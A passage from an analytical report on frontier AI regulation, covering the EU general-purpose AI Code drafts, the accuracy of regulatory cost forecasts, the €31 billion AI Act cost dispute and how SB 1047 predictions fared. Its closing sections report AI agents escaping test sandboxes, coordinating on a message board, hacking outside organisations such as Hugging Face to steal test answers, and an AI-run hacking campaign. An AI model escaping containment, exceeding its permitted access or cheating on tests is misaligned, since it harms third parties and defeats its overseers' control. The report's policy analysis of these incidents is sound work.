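This was a reasonable way to handle a disputed forecast, because the rule allowed for either a shortage or an adequate supply of evaluators in August 2025. However, whether the shortage lasts depends partly on the rule. Suppose companies release 30 models a year that need testing, and evaluators can handle only 12. A strict duty would delay 18 releases in its first year, but it would also give evaluators a reason to hire and train more people. If companies can easily use the exemption, few people will pay for extra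 evaluators, and the shortage that providers predicted will continue.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, reports that the March draft added a grace period until November 2025 and narrowed outside evaluation. A grace period suits a temporary shortage of evaluators better than an open-ended exemption, because it ends. The final Code kept an exemption for companies that cannot find evaluators and another for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already on the market. To use the first exemption, a company has to search early, for example with a public call that stays open for at least 20 business days, so a last-minute request to one laboratory is not enough.

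The chairs also changed the Code to address the second objection, about approval. The November draft would have required companies to send their safety reports to the AI Office before deciding to release a model. The December draft required the reports only at release, and the chairs made clear that a company could reject an evaluator's recommendations if it explained why. These changes followed from a prediction about how the rule would work in practice. They also make the testing less useful, because the AI Office has less time to act on a bad result.

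Testing after release was much less controversial. The chairs wrote that few participants had objected to it, so they only added detail. Companies would have to let outside researchers study their released models and could not retaliate against those who followed the rules. The December draft suggested granting researchers access within 30 days of a request. California's experts later recommended similar protection for researchers, but legislators did not include it in SB 53.

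### Copyright

EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them with computers, unless the owner has opted out. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting copyright and these opt-outs. Websites usually opt out with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs called crawlers should not collect. The file cannot block a crawler, so the system depends on companies choosing to follow it.

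All the drafts had a duty to follow robots.txt, but the drafters changed several other copyright duties:

- **Pirate websites.** In November, signatories had to take reasonable steps to avoid collecting pirated material, for example by excluding sites on a Commission watch list. The December version covered only "widely known" sites that infringe copyright on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate use. IAPP wrote that, under the final Code, the EU will maintain a list of sites to exclude.
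- **Data from others.** In November, companies had to check a supplier's respect for copyright before signing a contract for its data. In December, the drafters also asked them to inspect random samples of public datasets when they lacked sufficient assurances. The final Code has no separate duty to check datasets that other people collected.
- **Records of permission.** The November draft would have let the AI Office request information about a company's data sources and its permission to use protected works. The December copyright measures did not include this.
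- **Infringing output.** The November draft encouraged companies to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training material so closely that it can reproduce it. The final Code more generally requires safeguards against infringing output.

Copyright owners argued that they could not enforce their rights without knowing which works companies had used. Some developers argued that the duties went beyond EU copyright law. Neither side was satisfied with the result. A coalition of copyright owners called the Commission's package of rules for general-purpose models a betrayal of the Act's aims, and xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach.

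It is hard to tell which argument changed each clause. The chairs explained their changes to the safety duties in December but included no such notes in the copyright section. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the March draft's copyright section as a "simplified and clearer" version of the earlier measures. Simplification may explain why 11 copyright measures in December became six in March, but not why the drafters removed the duty to check other people's datasets, which had survived two rounds of comments.

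The importance of that duty depends on how much of a developer's text comes from datasets that others collected, which the public does not know. If the share is 70 percent, rules about the developer's own crawlers apply to only 30 percent of its text. If the developer collects nearly everything itself, the lost duty matters little. The drafters could have asked the companies for these shares in confidence.

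Cost predictions had a clearer effect on the treatment of small companies. The Act's preamble says that compliance should not impose an "excessive cost" on them, and in December the chairs excused them from most of the record-keeping for the copyright duties. The chairs did not estimate what the records would cost or how much copyright infringement small companies cause. An exemption based on size can also excuse a small company that trains on a very large collection of pirated books.

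### Predictions the chairs acted on

In November, the chairs proposed that any safety report a company sent to the AI Office be the same one it used internally to make decisions. This would have prevented companies from showing regulators a more reassuring version. Some participants predicted that the rule could lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff studied systemic risks. The chairs deleted the rule in December and mentioned this prediction in their explanation. Companies would instead have to give the reasoning behind their decisions.

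Their note cites no evidence for the prediction. It is plausible because a document that a regulator reads can later become evidence against a company, and a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody write it. The drafters could have checked whether drug companies or airlines do less safety research when they have to share internal reports. They accepted the prediction without that check and gave up an easy test of honesty, because under the new rule a company could write its reasoning after making the decision.

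The drafters also relied on their own forecast, assuming in all three drafts that only a small number of companies would have models with systemic risk. They warned that if this proved wrong, they might have to add tiers of duties focused on the most dangerous models. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm the assumption. This was a good use of a forecast because the drafters said in advance what they might change if it failed. But they never said how many companies would be too many, so people could still disagree about whether it had failed.

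Some changes had nothing to do with forecasts. In November, one clause required companies to report near misses, meaning serious incidents that almost happened, while another covered only the incidents themselves. The chairs noticed the mismatch and made near-miss reports voluntary. Like SB 53's narrower list of incidents, this leaves regulators with less information.

The drafters also put forecasting into the Code. In November, they proposed that each company estimate when it would develop models that showed signs of systemic risk. In December, they asked each company to estimate when its models would reach each further level of danger, and to state how uncertain those estimates were. A company could give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and had to describe the warning signs it expected to see first. The final Code still required companies to estimate these timelines.

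Newsom had wanted an analysis of AI's trajectory before he would accept a law like SB 1047. The Code instead makes companies produce part of that analysis while the rules are in force. If ten companies each made estimates for four risks and two levels of danger, the AI Office would have 80 forecasts to compare with later models, and could learn whether models tend to become dangerous sooner than their developers expect. A company has a reason to predict late dates, since early ones might attract attention, but it would also look careless if its models repeatedly reached a level of danger years earlier than it predicted.

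The December draft included performance indicators, such as the share of danger levels for which a company had given a timeline, with a target of 100 percent. The chairs dropped all the indicators in March and strengthened the reporting duties instead. LexisNexis described this as a shift from prescriptive rules to results. The reports may contain more useful detail, but they are harder to compare than percentages, so later predictions about whether companies followed the Code are harder to check.

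### Access and outside pressure

Model providers had more access to the chairs than other participants. The European Commission invited them to dedicated workshops in every drafting round because, it explained, the Code was mainly for them. They could also attend the general meetings. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024. The chairs based the November draft on that workshop and a public consultation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and the working groups discussed the draft a week after its publication.

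Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this special access had helped large technology companies weaken the Code. Several changes fit their account, including the narrower duty on outside evaluation. But providers knew the most about whether a duty was workable, so the chairs had a legitimate reason to consult them. In March, the chairs had announced plans for more workshops with civil society groups and with companies that build products on other companies' models.

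Some changes went against the providers' interests. The November draft would have required companies to review their safety policies once a year. The December draft changed this to every six months and added to the list of additional risks that companies had to consider. If lobbying alone had determined the text, these duties would probably not have become stricter after the first round of comments. A better test would compare the 354 submissions on the November draft with the changes in December, and count how often the chairs accepted proposals from companies and from civil society groups.

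The US government also put pressure on the drafters. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. The letter came too late to explain why the chairs made assessing discrimination risk optional in March or dropped the performance indicators, although American officials had criticized EU technology rules before then. It could have influenced changes between the March draft and the final Code, such as the removal of the duty to check other people's datasets. Technology companies had also objected to the copyright duties, so the timing alone does not show whose objection mattered.

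The companies' request for a two-year delay came too late to change much of the Code. They sent their letter a week before the final text came out, after the chairs had worked on it for nine months.

### Who signed, and why

A company that expected the Code to cost more than proving compliance in another way had a reason not to sign. Most of the large American developers signed, and so did Mistral AI, although it had asked for the Act's duties to be delayed. This is consistent with the Commission's prediction that the Code would be the easier way to comply, but companies may also have signed to please regulators or because they already did much of what the Code required.

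The commitment may also be temporary. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the Code as an interim measure until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A company that disliked some clauses could therefore expect another chance to argue about them.

Google signed the Code even though Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July 2025 that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Google's decision to sign suggests that it expected refusal to be worse, but is weak evidence about whether Europe would be better off without the rules.

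Meta refused to sign, for the reasons Kaplan gave. At the time, it also released the weights of its main models, and the chairs had asked in November how companies could monitor models that anyone could download. Releasing weights may have made the Code less attractive to Meta, but it did not make signing impossible, since Mistral AI signed and also released the weights of many of its models.

Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter and said the rest of the Code, which covered documentation and copyright, contained requirements that would be "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Opponents of SB 1047 had made a similar prediction about safety duties in California. Musk had supported that bill, so in both debates he accepted rules about catastrophic risk that some of his competitors opposed.

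## How accurate are forecasts of what regulation will cost?

American regulators have had to estimate the costs of their major rules since the Reagan administration, and economists have since checked some of those estimates. Officials have overestimated direct costs, such as equipment and paperwork, more often than they have underestimated them, and industry's own forecasts have been further off. In 2024, an analyst could have used this record as a reference class for SB 1047 or the EU Code. But the record has little on lost investment or slower innovation, which regulators almost never estimated and which opponents of both texts worried about most.

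### Estimates compared with later costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared official forecasts for 25 rules, mostly from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, with what the rules later cost. They generally called a forecast accurate if the later cost was within 25 percent of it. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, too low for 2 and accurate for 5. The economists could not tell for the other 6.

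The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, counts 15 overestimates, 3 underestimates and 11 accurate forecasts among them. Those add up to 29, so one of his figures must be slightly off, but the pattern is the same.

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, reviewed ten surveys of this kind. One was by the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal rulemaking, and others covered British and EU environmental rules. Hart Hodges had looked at 12 forecasts from industry instead of government. All 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost.

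| Survey | Whose forecasts | Forecasts checked | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | Mostly US agencies | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | US agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British environmental rules, 2006 | UK government | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| EU environmental rules, 2006 | Official estimates | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
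| Hodges, 1997 | Industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

These rows are not independent, because the Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Its result is much less lopsided than theirs. The cases aren't a random sample either, since economists can only check rules for which somebody later collected cost data. When the EPA reviewed four of its own rules, it reported that it often lacked comprehensive cost information (EPA 2014).

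### Why the forecasts were too high

The usual explanation for overestimates is that companies find cheaper ways to comply. When American regulators estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet manufacture the substitute HFC-134a commercially. By the early 1990s, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. Regulators also expected power plant scrubbers to remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulfur dioxide from smoke, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95 percent.

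Cheaper technology explains only part of the overestimation. Harrington and colleagues separated the cost of each unit of pollution removed from the total cost, and found that the EPA and OSHA had overestimated the unit cost about as often as they had underestimated it. The agencies' estimates of total cost were too high mainly because the rules removed less pollution than predicted, which also made the benefits smaller than expected. Sometimes there was less pollution to remove than the agencies had assumed. In other cases, companies did not fully comply, as with OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens.

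Rules also change after officials estimate their costs. Another study that Harrington and colleagues cite found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 rules it covered, and they suspected that the final estimates left out many of these changes. SB 1047 also changed after Encina Advisors studied its economic effects.

The last explanation is that regulators get most of their data from the companies they regulate, which have an interest in making a rule look expensive. But those companies also know their own costs best, so regulators can't simply ignore them. Industry forecasts might also be honest but still too high, if engineers look for cheaper methods only once a rule forces them to. And if companies protest and win a delay of several years, they have that time to find cheaper methods, so their original forecast ends up further above the actual cost than it would have if the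 rule had taken effect at once.

### Are the forecasts biased?

A forecaster who is right on average can still be too high most of the time. If a type of rule costs $60 million in three cases out of four and $220 million in the fourth, the average cost is $100 million. An analyst who can't tell the cases apart should forecast that amount, which will be too high three times out of four. The ratio of her forecast to the actual cost will also average 1.36, because dividing by the small costs produces large ratios.

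Simpson thinks most rules are probably fairly cheap and a few are very expensive. He tested for bias in the 18 pairs of forecasts and later costs that he considered usable, and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average. With so few pairs, he could easily have missed a moderate bias. His conclusion that some forecasts were too high and others too low is better supported. A lawmaker who cut every official estimate by a third would therefore be making a mistake, particularly if the rare expensive rules matter most.

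Dutch officials did better in 1989, when they forecast that eight environmental rules would cost slightly over €12 billion in total, only 13 percent above the later figure. Simpson cites researchers who credited good national statistics for the accuracy, which suggests that some of the error elsewhere is avoidable.

### Costs that official forecasts leave out

Harrington and colleagues noted that regulators always estimate the capital and operating costs of environmental rules but never estimate "discouraged investment" or "retarded innovation", mainly because there is no credible way to measure them for a single rule. Some economy-wide models estimate that the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 percent above direct spending, but nobody has tested those models against actual outcomes. An opponent of SB 1047 could therefore accept everything in the table above and still expect the bill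 to do serious damage.

The best evidence on these missing costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. According to Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, the European Commission's official forecast included what companies would save from having one set of rules, but not what they would spend on following it.

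*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to American deals, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6 percent and the average EU deal shrank by 39.6 percent. This comparison would overstate the drop if investors moved money from Europe to America, because it would count the same money as both a European loss and an American gain. The drop may also have been partly temporary, if some investors only waited a few months to see how strictly governments would enforce the law.

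*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the arrival of new ones. Losing an app that nobody uses does little harm. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will become popular. But most apps are available worldwide, so there was no obvious unaffected group to compare them with. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in 2018, which makes it harder to tell how much of the fall GDPR caused. Neither study estimates the value of the privacy that people gained.

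GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles Europeans' personal data, including two-person startups. SB 1047 targeted only the largest developers, so these studies are a weak guide to its direct effects. They are more relevant to the fear that large developers would stop releasing open models, because that would also hurt small companies that build on those models.

The most quoted forecast of this kind is for California's privacy law. In 2019, consultants working for the state attorney general estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance, or 1.8 percent of the state's yearly output. They assumed a cost for each size of company, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest, and multiplied it by the number of companies of that size they expected the law to cover. Wrongly including 100,000 of the smallest companies would therefore add $5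 billion to the estimate. Nobody seems to have measured what companies actually spent, so the forecast's accuracy is unknown.

### The €31 billion dispute

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published it in July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the Act. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

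Mueller took his numbers from a study the Commission paid for, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In it, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues considered a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated that meeting the Act's requirements, such as keeping records and testing for accuracy, would cost up to €29,277 a year, about 17 percent of the system's value.

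Two months later, several of the study's authors replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by their Brussels think tank, CEPS. They wrote that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17 percent by all the money they expected Europe to invest in AI. The arithmetic supports them, since their faster-growth forecast had EU investment of about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2 percent of that is €31.3 billion. Mueller's figure for 2025 alone in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, €10.9 billion, is slightly below the study's €11.4 billion, so he may have made a small adjustment.

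CEPS objected that Mueller had overlooked two things. First, most of the Act's requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide which students a school admits. The Commission expected these to be 5 to 15 percent of all systems, and Renda and colleagues had assumed 10 percent. Second, many companies already do some of what the Act requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate. The table shows the total recomputed with each assumption changed, using the study's yearly figures.

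| Assumptions | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, companies start from nothing | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, companies already do part of the work | €24.2 billion |
| 10 percent of systems, companies start from nothing | €3.1 billion |
| 10 percent of systems, companies already do part of the work | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus outside checks before a system goes on sale | €4.4 billion |

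Nearly all of the gap comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Mueller agreed that this was the central issue, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He noted in his own report that high-risk uses occur in sectors that make up about 35 percent of the economy. If 35 percent of AI systems were high-risk, the total would be about €11 billion before allowing for existing practice. But the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors, so 35 percent is probably much too high. The total would reach €31 billion only if every AI system in Europe were high-risk.

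The same assumption undermines the prediction about investment. If a 17 percent cost falls on a tenth of AI systems, the average cost across all of them is 1.7 percent, which is unlikely to reduce total investment by almost 20 percent. A drop that large would need another cause, such as investors avoiding Europe because they don't know which systems the cost will apply to.

CEPS had a weaker case on small companies. It objected to Mueller's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. But the study itself estimates that a company with 100 employees would pay between €264,400 and €401,450 in the first year if it had no quality management system, the set of internal procedures that the Act requires. Mueller's "up to €400,000" is about the top of that range. A company that already had such a system would pay between €189,150 and €246,200, and costs would fall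 after the first year in either case.

The study's own numbers could also be too low or too high. Renda and colleagues valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts they consulted thought too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would add about €2 billion to the €2.4 billion total. But their investment forecast may have been far too high. They expected EU companies to invest €66 billion in AI in 2025, while the Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *AI Watch*, projected €22.4 billion if recent growth continued, even though it also counted spending on skills and data. With the lower figure, the 2025 cost under Mueller's assumptions falls from €11.4 billion to €3.9 billion.

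Both sides left out the costs that are hardest to measure. Renda and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the delay before a product reaches the market, although they called it a major cost. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) says that Mueller's total excludes deterred investment in startups and the departure of entrepreneurs. A report published by the UK government criticized the Commission's study for covering only compliance costs, and not how much of them customers would pay or how uncertainty would affect the market.

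The dispute remains unsettled. Renda and colleagues expected the Act to take effect in 2022, but it entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements for high-risk systems still did not apply at the end of 2025. Because of this delay, which neither side had considered, companies spent much less on those requirements from 2021 to 2025 than either side had forecast. In March 2026, an industry opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cited the trade association DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That is about twice the study's figure for 2025 and less than a third of Mueller's, but it is another estimate from an interested party.

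### Forecasts of benefits

Economists have also checked forecasts of benefits, but usually only in part. Harrington and colleagues compared predicted and actual reductions in pollution or exposure for 23 rules. Agencies had predicted too large a reduction for 9, too small a reduction for 4 and about the right one for 10. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits in a later project with nine case studies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that officials in that project had overestimated benefits by at least 25 percent for 10 of 22 rules and underestimated them for 6.

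A lawmaker who lowers cost forecasts because of this record should also lower the forecasts of benefits. If a law costs half as much as expected because half the companies ignore it, it may be no better value for money.

These checks were possible because pollution happens every day and instruments can measure it. A catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 described would be rare. If a law cut the chance of one from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90 percent to about 95 percent. A researcher could therefore learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the law worked. She could check whether companies tested their models and whether the safeguards withstood attacks, but she would need another forecast to estimate how many lives the law saved.

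### Applying the record to a few AI developers

An analyst estimating the direct costs of SB 1047 could have avoided the problem that produced the €31 billion figure. Few companies could spend $100 million on training one model, so she could have named most of them and estimated the cost of an audit and a safety team for each. Even a $5 million compliance program would be only 5 percent of a $100 million training run. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) took this approach to the AI Act's proposed rules for general-purpose models, comparing compliance costs with the total investment needed to build one.

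The record also gave her a reason to distrust industry's forecasts. Hodges's results suggest starting at less than half of any figure an industry group supplies, but Encina had not supplied one, so she had little to correct.

She would also have had to ask whether the reasons for past overestimates applied. Of the rules that Harrington and colleagues studied, 8 used fees or tradable permits, which let companies choose how to comply, and agencies overestimated the unit costs of 7 of those 8. SB 1047 left developers some choice over their safeguards but required an annual outside audit, which they couldn't replace with something cheaper. Faster AI progress could make testing cheaper by automating it, or more expensive because more capable models can do more things that need testing.

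The small number of developers makes the indirect costs harder to forecast. When a rule covers thousands of factories, one manager's unusual decision hardly affects the total. Under SB 1047, a decision by Meta to stop publishing its model weights could have cost Californian startups more than all the developers together would have spent on audits. The average across 25 pollution and workplace rules does not help predict what Meta would have done.

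## Which predictions about frontier AI laws have come true so far?

By December 2026, predictions about what AI models would soon do had held up better than predictions about what laws would do to the AI industry. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organizations' computers. Some opponents of SB 1047 had called such risks science fiction. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, though. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so most of the predictions about the bill itself can't be checked.

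### The limits of the test

SB 53 and the EU Code are the nearest substitutes for SB 1047, and both are less demanding for developers. SB 53 doesn't require audits or ban the release of dangerous models, and companies can decline to sign the Code.

SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, so some of its results are better evidence about SB 1047 than others. If companies had left California because of SB 53, opponents could reasonably have said that SB 1047 would have driven out even more. That companies stayed is weaker evidence, because a heavier law might still have pushed some of them out. For safety, success is the stronger evidence, since a disaster that SB 53 prevented would count in favor of SB 1047, while an incident it failed to prevent may only mean that the law was too weak.

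There has also been little time to test the predictions. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California had no frontier safety law in force in 2025, so both sides would have expected the good year its AI companies had.

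The table below compares eleven predictions with what had happened by December 2026.

| Prediction | Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encina Advisors and OpenAI: companies and engineers will leave California | Headquarters, and the Bay Area's share of AI startup funding | OpenAI is still in San Francisco. The funding share was about 60 percent in 2025, up from 52.6 percent in 2023. | Untestable for SB 1047, no sign of it under SB 53 |
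| LeCun and Newsom: fewer open models | New models with published weights | Releases continued, but SB 53 has no release ban | Untestable |
| Assembly committee staff: duties are "not onerous" | Compliance costs | SB 53 does not make developers disclose them | Untestable |
| Encode Justice: models above 10^26 operations will emerge soon | First such model | Probably Grok 3, in February 2025 | Held |
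| Newsom: smaller models may be equally or more dangerous | Tests of dangerous abilities | Small general models trail the leading ones. Small biology models are a better case for his view. | Untestable as worded |
| Anthropic: a potential for serious misuse in as little as 1–3 years | Documented misuse | A spying campaign run largely by AI, 13 months later | Held for hacking |
| Chamber of Progress: "nightmare scenarios" have no basis in reality | Models acting outside human control | Agents attacked outside organizations, without mass casualties | Failed for loss of control |
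| Anthropic and Wiener: Congress will not act in time | A federal safety law | None | Held so far |
| OpenAI: a patchwork of state laws | Laws in other states | New York and Illinois passed laws similar to SB 53 | Mostly failed |
| Meta: the Code will throttle frontier models in Europe | Models withheld from the EU | Some withheld, for several possible reasons | Untestable so far |
| European Commission: signing the Code brings legal certainty | Disputes over the rules | Signatories and non-signatories face the same dispute about testing | Untestable so far |

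### Companies and money

Encina took its funding figure from the data company Crunchbase. For 2025, Crunchbase counted about $202 billion of AI funding worldwide, of which about $122 billion went to the Bay Area. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round. Without that round, the Bay Area's share was about 51 percent, almost the same as in 2023.

Encina also expected small startups to suffer, and the number of deals measures that better than the share of funding does. The Bay Area had 52.6 percent of the money in 2023 but only 16.6 percent of the deals, so its average deal was more than five times as large as the average elsewhere. Many small startups could leave California without changing the funding share much, while OpenAI's departure alone would cut it sharply.

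The Forbes list is a worse guide because Forbes chooses the companies again every year. Encina counted 32 California companies among the 50 on the 2024 list, but a new count would mix companies that left the state with companies that dropped off the list. Following the original 32 until the end of 2027 would avoid this problem, but that date is still a year away.

Someone would then have to find out why each company left. In July 2024, for example, Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas. He blamed a state law about schools and children's gender identity, and he supported SB 1047 the next month.

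OpenAI had also predicted slower innovation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes "striking advances" in AI in the year after the law passed, in areas from mathematics to coding. Opponents can reply that progress would have been faster without the law. OpenAI did slow some of its training in August 2026, but it did so because its own agents had hacked another company. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, OpenAI also paused part of its work on frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards.

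### Open models

Developers have released many open models since the veto, including R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, Meta's Llama 4 in April, Kimi K2 from China's Moonshot AI in July, and gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open language model since 2019, in August. All four came out before SB 53 took effect. In September 2026, Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that "countless" open models were free to download and that many came from overseas.

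SB 1047 would probably not have covered any of the four models. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, well below the bill's $100 million threshold. Even if the chips had run at full speed the whole time, they would have performed fewer than 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10^26. LeCun's prediction was therefore about larger open models, and it cannot be tested under SB 53, which does not restrict their release.

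### Compute thresholds and smaller models

Encode Justice was right that models trained with more than 10^26 operations would emerge soon. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, five months after the SB 1047 veto, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimated that it used more than that many.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated how many models would exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected about 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning gave a 90 percent chance that there would be between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Nobody has the exact count of current models needed to check either forecast. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, and California's SB 53 does not require them to register their models, so there is no public record of which models have crossed the law's threshold.

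Newsom's claim that smaller models could be as dangerous as the largest ones has held up poorly so far for general-purpose models. In August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, one of the company's leading closed models. But Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card trail the leading models by about a year or less. A threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss smaller models that later match it.

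Specialized models are better evidence for Newsom's prediction. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo, a family of models trained on genetic sequences, to design new viruses, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The largest Evo model was trained with about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of SB 1047's threshold. The new viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Nobody has shown that a small model can do the same with a human virus. If one could, SB 53, which Newsom signed, would not cover it either, because its compute threshold is the same as SB 1047's.

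### Misuse by people

On 21 August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in September. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said the attackers had succeeded in a small number of cases.

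Anthropic predicted only a potential for misuse, so actual misuse more than confirms its hacking forecast. There has been no comparable case with biological weapons, and the forecast's three years end in August 2027. Anthropic is the source of the forecast and most of the evidence.

The same problem affects OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to rate a model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. The rating is the company's own judgment of what the model could do and does not mean anyone has used it to cause damage. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said in October that companies' warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be part of their marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

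### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, but nobody had asked them to attack outside organizations. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 joined the attack. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found no effect on its customers' other models and datasets.

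Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems. Meta has also disclosed incidents. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and OpenAI said in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents."

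These accounts mention no deaths, injuries or dollar estimates of the damage. Even if all 80 incidents had cost their victims $1 million each, the total would be $80 million, less than a sixth of the $500 million threshold in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face resembled one kind of critical harm in the bill, crimes by a model acting largely on its own, but it was far too small to qualify.

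Wiener told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He is right about the critics who said these risks would not appear anytime soon. But supporters of SB 1047 also warned about mass casualties, and the incidents are mixed evidence on that warning. If each escape had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 80 of them without one would be less than 2 percent, so 5 percent is probably too high. If each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of getting through all 80 would be about 45 percent, so the record does not rule out a risk that most people would find alarming. The record is even weaker evidence about future models, which may do more damage when they escape. Ziosi expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

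### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because the bill could apply in several ways. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors and is now at Encode AI, said California could by now have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures to prevent loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

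The bill's text partly supports these claims. It required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and the types it listed included a model acting on its own, without a user's request. OpenAI's agents did act on their own, but it is less clear that stealing test answers made mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely.

The best argument for the bill is that it could have alerted the state before the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If that had counted as an incident, the company would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, who could have started asking questions about two months before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI would have had little incentive to look closely at an odd event that it might then have to report, so the benefit depends on whether it would have recognized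 what the activity was.

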